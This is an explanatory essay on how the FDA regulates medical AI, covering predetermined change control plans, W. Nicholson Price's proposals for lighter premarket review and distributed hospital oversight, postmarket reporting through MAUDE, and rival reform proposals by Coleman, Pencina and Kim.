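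Price objects to rapid change without validation, but he has not argued that LLMs need entirely separate rules. In a 2025 article on European device law, he and Hannah Louise Smith responded to scholars who wanted a very different approach by stressing the similarities between specialized medical LLMs and existing devices.

Many manufacturers will also build their products on a model that another company controls. A PCCP lists the changes that a manufacturer intends to make, but if the other company updates the model, the medical device may change without its manufacturer deciding to change it. In August 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA asked for comments on how manufacturers could use contracts or technical controls to detect and respond to such updates, according to Covington. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thought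 PCCPs could help with generative AI but that FDA might also have to update its quality-system rules. Under those rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct change.

The discussion paper did not change FDA's policy, and it drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA has since made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

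### Too strict or too permissive?

Some scholars object that FDA's approach keeps algorithms locked. Price cites Boris Babic and colleagues, who argued in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019) that FDA's reluctance to authorize adaptive systems limits the potential of medical AI. Price had made a similar complaint in 2017. PCCPs partly address this complaint by letting developers improve a device repeatedly without returning to FDA each time. But they have not yet led to the continuously learning software that Babic and colleagues had in mind, and Price notes that others have called for rules that would allow truly continuous updates.

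PCCPs may also be too burdensome for the changes they do allow. A manufacturer has to predict its future updates, design tests for them and defend the whole plan before it has sold the device. If its predictions are wrong, that work is wasted and the manufacturer may still need a new submission. This burden could help explain why so few devices have a plan, but Dabek and colleagues did not establish the cause.

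One can also argue that PCCPs are too permissive. FDA reviews the manufacturer's test methods in advance, but the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether a new version has passed. In 2017 Price warned that biases or mistakes a developer made when building an algorithm could also impair the developer's ability to find problems later. For example, a developer that overlooked a group of patients in its original data might leave the same group out of the tests for every update.

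As a partial safeguard, FDA proposed in 2019 that manufacturers report periodically on the updates they made under a plan and on the software's performance. It noted that new reporting mechanisms might require further authority from Congress.

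## What oversight does Price want beyond premarket review, and could it work?

Under a PCCP, the manufacturer tests its own updates and may overlook its own mistakes. Price wanted more people to check. His 2017 proposal would have let most algorithms reach the market more easily, then relied on FDA, hospitals, insurers and clinicians to find out which ones worked.

### The 2017 design

Price wanted FDA to grade premarket review by risk. Developers of low-risk algorithms would do little more than register. Algorithms that directly influence critical choices, such as whether to operate or prescribe chemotherapy, would face a moderate review, but usually not full premarket approval. FDA would then watch more closely after launch. He modeled this on the agency's 2015 program for devices that treat life-threatening conditions, under which FDA accepted more uncertainty before approval and could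 demand more data afterwards.

Price knew that FDA's postmarket surveillance had a poor record. Compliance was low, partly because much of the reporting was voluntary and the agency had too few resources to enforce the rest. He hoped that Congress would give it more money and authority, and that better-connected health records would make problems easier to spot. He also wanted FDA to share the work with others.

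Because outsiders can only help if they have information, Price wanted FDA to make developers disclose how they built an algorithm, what data they used and, as far as they knew, how it worked. He thought this would probably require a new statute. With this information, hospitals could compare products before installing them, and insurers could refuse to pay for bad ones. He expected less from individual clinicians, but thought specialist societies could publish guidelines on choosing software. He noted that this could be awkward for radiologists, who would be recommending programs that might automate part of their own job.

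Mandatory disclosure often fails because consumers do not use the information. Price argued that the information here would go to hospitals and insurers, which have more expertise than patients. A harder problem is that developers rely on secrecy to protect their investment. Price suggested delaying disclosure to give them a head start, or barring competitors from using the data to build their own algorithms. He also thought many developers would give up some secrecy in return for a faster route to market. They now seem to have less reason to accept that trade, because 510(k) clearance has given most of them a fairly quick route without the disclosure.

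### Opacity and risk

The case for lighter review depends partly on Price's argument that an algorithm's opacity can vary independently of its risk. An error in a simple, readable formula for insulin doses could kill a patient, while an error in his example of an opaque baldness predictor could not. Price thought FDA had failed to separate opacity from risk in its 2014 proposal on laboratory-developed tests. Stricter rules for opacity would also place the greatest burden on developers who use black-box methods because they are quick and cheap.

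Price is right that opacity doesn't determine how bad an error would be. But risk also depends on how often errors happen and whether anyone catches them. Suppose two algorithms choose between the same chemotherapy drugs and each is wrong for one patient in 20, but doctors can follow the reasoning of only one. They are more likely to catch that one's mistakes. Opacity therefore seems a good reason for extra scrutiny only when the stakes are high.

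Price also overstated FDA's position when he wrote that the proposal treated all tests with opaque algorithms as high-risk. He wrote elsewhere in the article that the agency planned to weigh several factors, including the consequences of an error and what other information doctors had.

Laboratory-developed tests also gave Price his best evidence against leaving developers without oversight. One test was supposed to predict how patients would respond to statins, but the genetic variation it relied on turned out to have no relationship to the response. Patients had received more than 150,000 of these tests before anyone verified this. Theranos, which promised to run many blood tests from a finger prick, kept its methods secret until a journalist and then federal inspectors exposed serious problems.

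FDA postponed its plan in 2016, but in May 2024 it issued a final rule that would have phased out enforcement discretion for most of these tests over four years. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that FDA lacked authority over the tests because they are laboratory services rather than devices. FDA restored its old regulation that September. Neither the strict regime Price feared nor the lighter review with mandatory disclosure he proposed has taken effect.

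### Reviewing developers instead of products

Another set of federal rules certifies clinical laboratories according to the complexity of the tests they perform. Price suggested that FDA could likewise review an algorithm's developer instead of each algorithm. The agency had just done something similar for the genetic-testing company 23andMe. In April 2017, it authorized an initial ten tests and said it intended to exempt the company's later genetic-health-risk tests from premarket review.

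FDA explored this approach for software in its Pre-Cert pilot. Kim (2026) writes in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the agency chose nine companies it considered excellent in areas such as quality, patient safety and cybersecurity, and tested a streamlined route for their products. Some senators objected that FDA was exceeding its legal authority. The agency conceded the point when it ended the pilot in 2022.

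Because the obstacle was legal, the pilot did not show whether trusted developers make safer algorithms. There is some reason to doubt that they do. Epic, the largest vendor of electronic health records, has experience and close ties to hospitals, yet its widely used sepsis predictor performed badly when outside researchers tested it.

### Cortez's case for firmer rules

Nathan Cortez, a law professor whose work Price discusses at length, thought FDA had already been too informal about software. Loose oversight lets poor products onto the market, and the injuries they cause make customers distrust good products too. Cortez wanted clearer, stricter rules that would discipline the industry and let companies know what to expect.

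Price agreed that bad products could damage trust, but he preferred to start with a light, tentative policy and revise it as evidence came in. He admitted that this policy might become entrenched. Regulators need considerable effort to keep revising a policy, and companies that have built their business around light rules will resist stricter ones.

Events since 2017 have given that worry some support. Premarket review of medical AI has been fairly light, but the strong monitoring that was supposed to balance it did not follow. FDA never adopted Price's whole plan, so this is not a fair test of it, but it does suggest that lighter review is much easier to get than strong monitoring.

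### Why central review is not enough

In *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* (2022), Price placed much more emphasis on oversight by hospitals, partly because FDA never sees many of the algorithms they use. Hospitals build some themselves, and others come with their electronic record systems. FDA's September 2021 list of authorized AI devices included nothing from the record-system vendors Epic and Cerner.

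The other reason applies even to products that FDA does review. The same algorithm can perform differently from one hospital to the next, so a central reviewer cannot say how well it will work in each. Some tasks should transfer easily between hospitals, such as reading a photograph of a retina taken with a standard camera, which ought to mean the same thing in Boston as in Alabama. Predicting which patients will deteriorate is harder to transfer, because the prediction depends on who the patients are, how the hospital treats them and what its staff record.

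One input to Epic's sepsis predictor was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, a typical response to sepsis. Price suggests that this may explain the predictor's poor performance. An algorithm that relies on this kind of input may be partly detecting the doctor's own suspicion, and it will behave differently where doctors order antibiotics earlier or later.

Price calls this problem contextual bias. In *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (2019), he traced it partly to where developers get their data. More than 500 AI studies had used the same public dataset from a Harvard-affiliated hospital in Boston. Well-resourced hospitals adopted electronic records earlier and can better afford the staff and legal work needed to turn records into research data. These hospitals' prestige also helps developers sell the product. Price thought such data might ease FDA review. If so, central review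 could encourage developers to train on data from patients unlike those in most hospitals.

How people use the software matters too. An alert that helps in a well-staffed hospital may be ignored in a busy clinic. Price cites a study by David Lyell and colleagues of safety problems reported to FDA. Most of the problems were technical, but those involving how people used the device were four times as likely to harm patients.

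An algorithm that fits well at first can also gradually lose accuracy, which is known as drift. This can happen because hospitals change their treatments and equipment, and clinicians may change their behavior in response to the algorithm.

### Local oversight and its cost

Price wants distributed governance, his term for oversight carried out partly in the hospitals and clinics that use the AI. He does not want it to replace FDA.

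At Duke, clinical leaders first decide what an algorithm should improve. Staff test it on old records and then on current ones, and run it in the background, where it cannot affect care. It must then pass a further study on new patients before doctors can use it routinely. The University of Michigan has a committee that runs models in the background for at least six months. Price learned this by interviewing people involved in the two systems. His account shows how much work the systems take, but does not establish that patients do better as a result.

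Most hospitals cannot copy them. Price says that relying on each site to create its own system is "frankly, a recipe for failure". Small rural hospitals may have nobody who can run a model in the background, let alone a committee of specialists with time to study the results. AI could also help these hospitals most, because they have the fewest medical specialists.

In a footnote to his 2026 article, Price cites a 2017 estimate by Mark Sendak and colleagues that validating one kidney algorithm and fitting it into a hospital's routine would cost $90,000, compared with more than $215,000 to develop it from scratch. Price uses the comparison to argue that putting AI into practice is relatively cheap. But the figure looks discouraging for a small hospital, which would spend $900,000 on ten algorithms if each cost that much, and would still have to monitor them afterwards.

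Price proposes that outside organizations do some of the work, as the nonprofit OCHIN does when it vets products and connects them to its members' record systems. He also proposes that governments pay for shared tools, representative datasets and practical guides. He wants the guides to identify which checks a hospital can skip if it lacks the resources to do them all, and which are so important that a hospital unable to do them should not use the algorithm. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, has proposed a national network of laboratories that would test algorithms and keep monitoring them.

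An outside laboratory can tell a hospital that an algorithm generally works, but someone still has to check whether it works on that hospital's patients.

### What FDA's reports miss

FDA's main source of information about problems with devices after they are sold is a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties and do not have to report malfunctions. Clinicians and patients do not have to report anything. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of the reports for medical devices of all kinds.

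Price cites a study in which Boris Babic and colleagues examined the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Five devices accounted for 98% of the reports. Most reports described the problem only as a "malfunction", and many omitted details such as the date or place of the event.

Those five devices may account for 98% of the reports because they had more users or manufacturers that reported more diligently, rather than because they were the most dangerous. MAUDE can't show which explanation is right, and according to Kim, FDA says the database is not meant for calculating how often a device causes harm. Nor does the small number of reports on all the other devices show that they are safe.

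Better compliance would solve only part of the problem. If an algorithm and the radiologist both miss a tumor, there may be no event to report until much later, and perhaps nobody will connect the missed tumor to the software. A gradual loss of accuracy across thousands of patients is even less likely to produce a report about any one of them.

Nearly a third of MAUDE reports for all devices also arrive late, most of those by more than six months. Branden Lee and colleagues, whom Price also cites, found that 43% of AI device recalls happened within a year of clearance, so a late report may miss the period when many problems emerge. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of all AI devices, and it may look high because many of the devices are too new to have shown problems that take five years to emerge.

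Hospitals that want to monitor algorithms themselves often lack a baseline. Most of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied had no reported results by sex. A hospital can measure an algorithm's accuracy for women today, but without the original figure it cannot tell whether that accuracy has fallen.

### Monitoring that also shares successes

In 2026 Price argued that monitoring should identify successes as well as failures. If an algorithm works unusually well for one group of patients, or a hospital finds a better way to respond to its alerts, other hospitals should hear about it. Safety reports would normally leave out such findings.

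The idea comes from the "learning health system", which the Institute of Medicine described in 2007. Hospitals in such a system record how treatment goes, study the results and use them to change care. The last step is usually the hardest, because clinicians have to learn new habits. Price thinks AI could make it easier, since developers can build the findings into software that clinicians already use.

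A commercial version already exists in Epic's Cosmos, which draws on anonymized records from many health systems to show clinicians what happened to similar patients. Only customers that contribute their own data can use it. Price wants this kind of learning to reach hospitals outside one company's network.

He saw an opportunity in September 2025, when FDA asked for public comment on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. The agency wanted advice on detecting drift, choosing performance measures, combining human and automated checks, and using patient outcomes and user feedback to improve models. Price proposed that any resulting system record good results as well as bad ones. The request did not require monitoring, and FDA was still seeking advice on related questions in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI.

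Some successes would be easy to share, because a system that reports accuracy by age and sex will record good results as well as bad ones. It is harder to report automatically that an alert works better when it goes to a nurse rather than a doctor. For such lessons, Price suggests standard written accounts and collections of good practice.

### Incentives and funding

Price would make companies and hospitals share this information. He doubts that sharing would do much to discourage hospitals from working out better methods, even though competitors could copy them for free, because hospitals mostly improve their methods to make their own care work better. Changing a routine also costs less than inventing a new drug or device.

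This is more convincing for hospitals than for software companies. A company may regard detailed performance data as a large part of its competitive advantage, and Epic already uses access to Cosmos to persuade customers to share their own data. Price responds that nobody should treat information about how well medical AI performs as private property. He prefers to attach disclosure conditions to future funding or authorizations, which would reduce the risk that courts treat the policy as a taking of trade secrets.

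Money is the bigger obstacle. Price, Mark Sendak and Suresh Balu had argued earlier that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring. So rich hospitals may see little reason to do it, and poor ones may be unable to. Price hopes hospitals and developers could reuse any systems FDA requires for safety monitoring, with grants covering some of the remaining cost. He also suggests that Medicare and Medicaid pay for AI use only if hospitals report how the AI performs. The agency that runs those programs already ties some payments to hospital readmission rates.

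The Medicare idea is the most promising of these because it pairs funding with a duty to report. But the funding would have to cover the real cost of monitoring, or small hospitals might avoid AI. Federal policy has also moved toward less oversight in at least one area. In December 2025 the Trump administration proposed to roll back parts of a rule that requires vendors to disclose how they trained the AI in electronic health records and how well it performs.

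### Rival proposals

Coleman and Pencina (2025) propose a cheaper plan in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*. They would concentrate on devices that can give different answers to the same input and could seriously harm patients. Some manufacturers would periodically repeat their original tests, less often if the results stayed stable. For other devices, software would search hospital records for errors and send anonymous summaries to a shared registry. Participation would be voluntary, and hospitals would not need to hire AI specialists.

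Pencina is the chief data scientist at Duke Health, so the plan comes partly from someone who knows what local oversight involves. Its low cost would help the hospitals Price worries about. But because it focuses on inconsistent answers, it seems to miss that a locked algorithm can become less accurate as patients change, even though it always gives the same answer to the same input. Repeating the original tests would not reveal this unless hospitals added new data, which the plan allows but does not require.

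Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to volunteer to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Manufacturers already have these motives, yet reporting is still poor. A company might also worry that a registry would give injured patients evidence against it.

Kim wants a much bigger change and argues that AI is not a medical device at all. Congress wrote the device rules for physical objects. Reviewers can learn a good deal about how a physical object will behave from its design, but much less about how a machine-learning model will. When researchers repeatedly retrained one language model, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Kim concludes that 510(k) reviewers learn little by asking whether two models have similar technology.

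Kim's claim is stronger as an argument for changing the law than as a reading of current law, where it conflicts with Price's inference from the Cures Act that at least some software is a device. Kim considers regulating AI like drugs, which regulators also test without fully understanding how they work, but prefers a new FDA center for medical AI. Price had warned that clinical trials could make algorithms slow and expensive to develop. Kim replies that AI trials don't have to resemble drug trials, because developers can test many models on the same recent patient data before trying the best ones in clinics.

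Kim also doubts that FDA can make up for weak premarket review by monitoring devices later, because many of its earlier monitoring programs suffered from incomplete data and poor compliance. Price accepts much of that history, but his plan is more vulnerable to the same problems than Kim's because it relies on monitoring to catch what a lighter premarket review misses.

The best evidence for more testing before sale is a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for radiology. Seventy were less accurate on data from outside their original source. About half of the systems lost a little accuracy, but a few lost more than 20%. Kim takes these results as a reason to require realistic tests before sale. They also support Price's case for local checks, because a product that passes at three outside hospitals may still fail at a fourth.

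One of Kim's smaller proposals would fit well with Price's plan. Congress could require a new AI device to perform at least as well as its predicate on recent data that the developer did not use for training. This would cost far less than a full clinical trial and would keep some of the worst products away from small hospitals, which are the least able to detect them.
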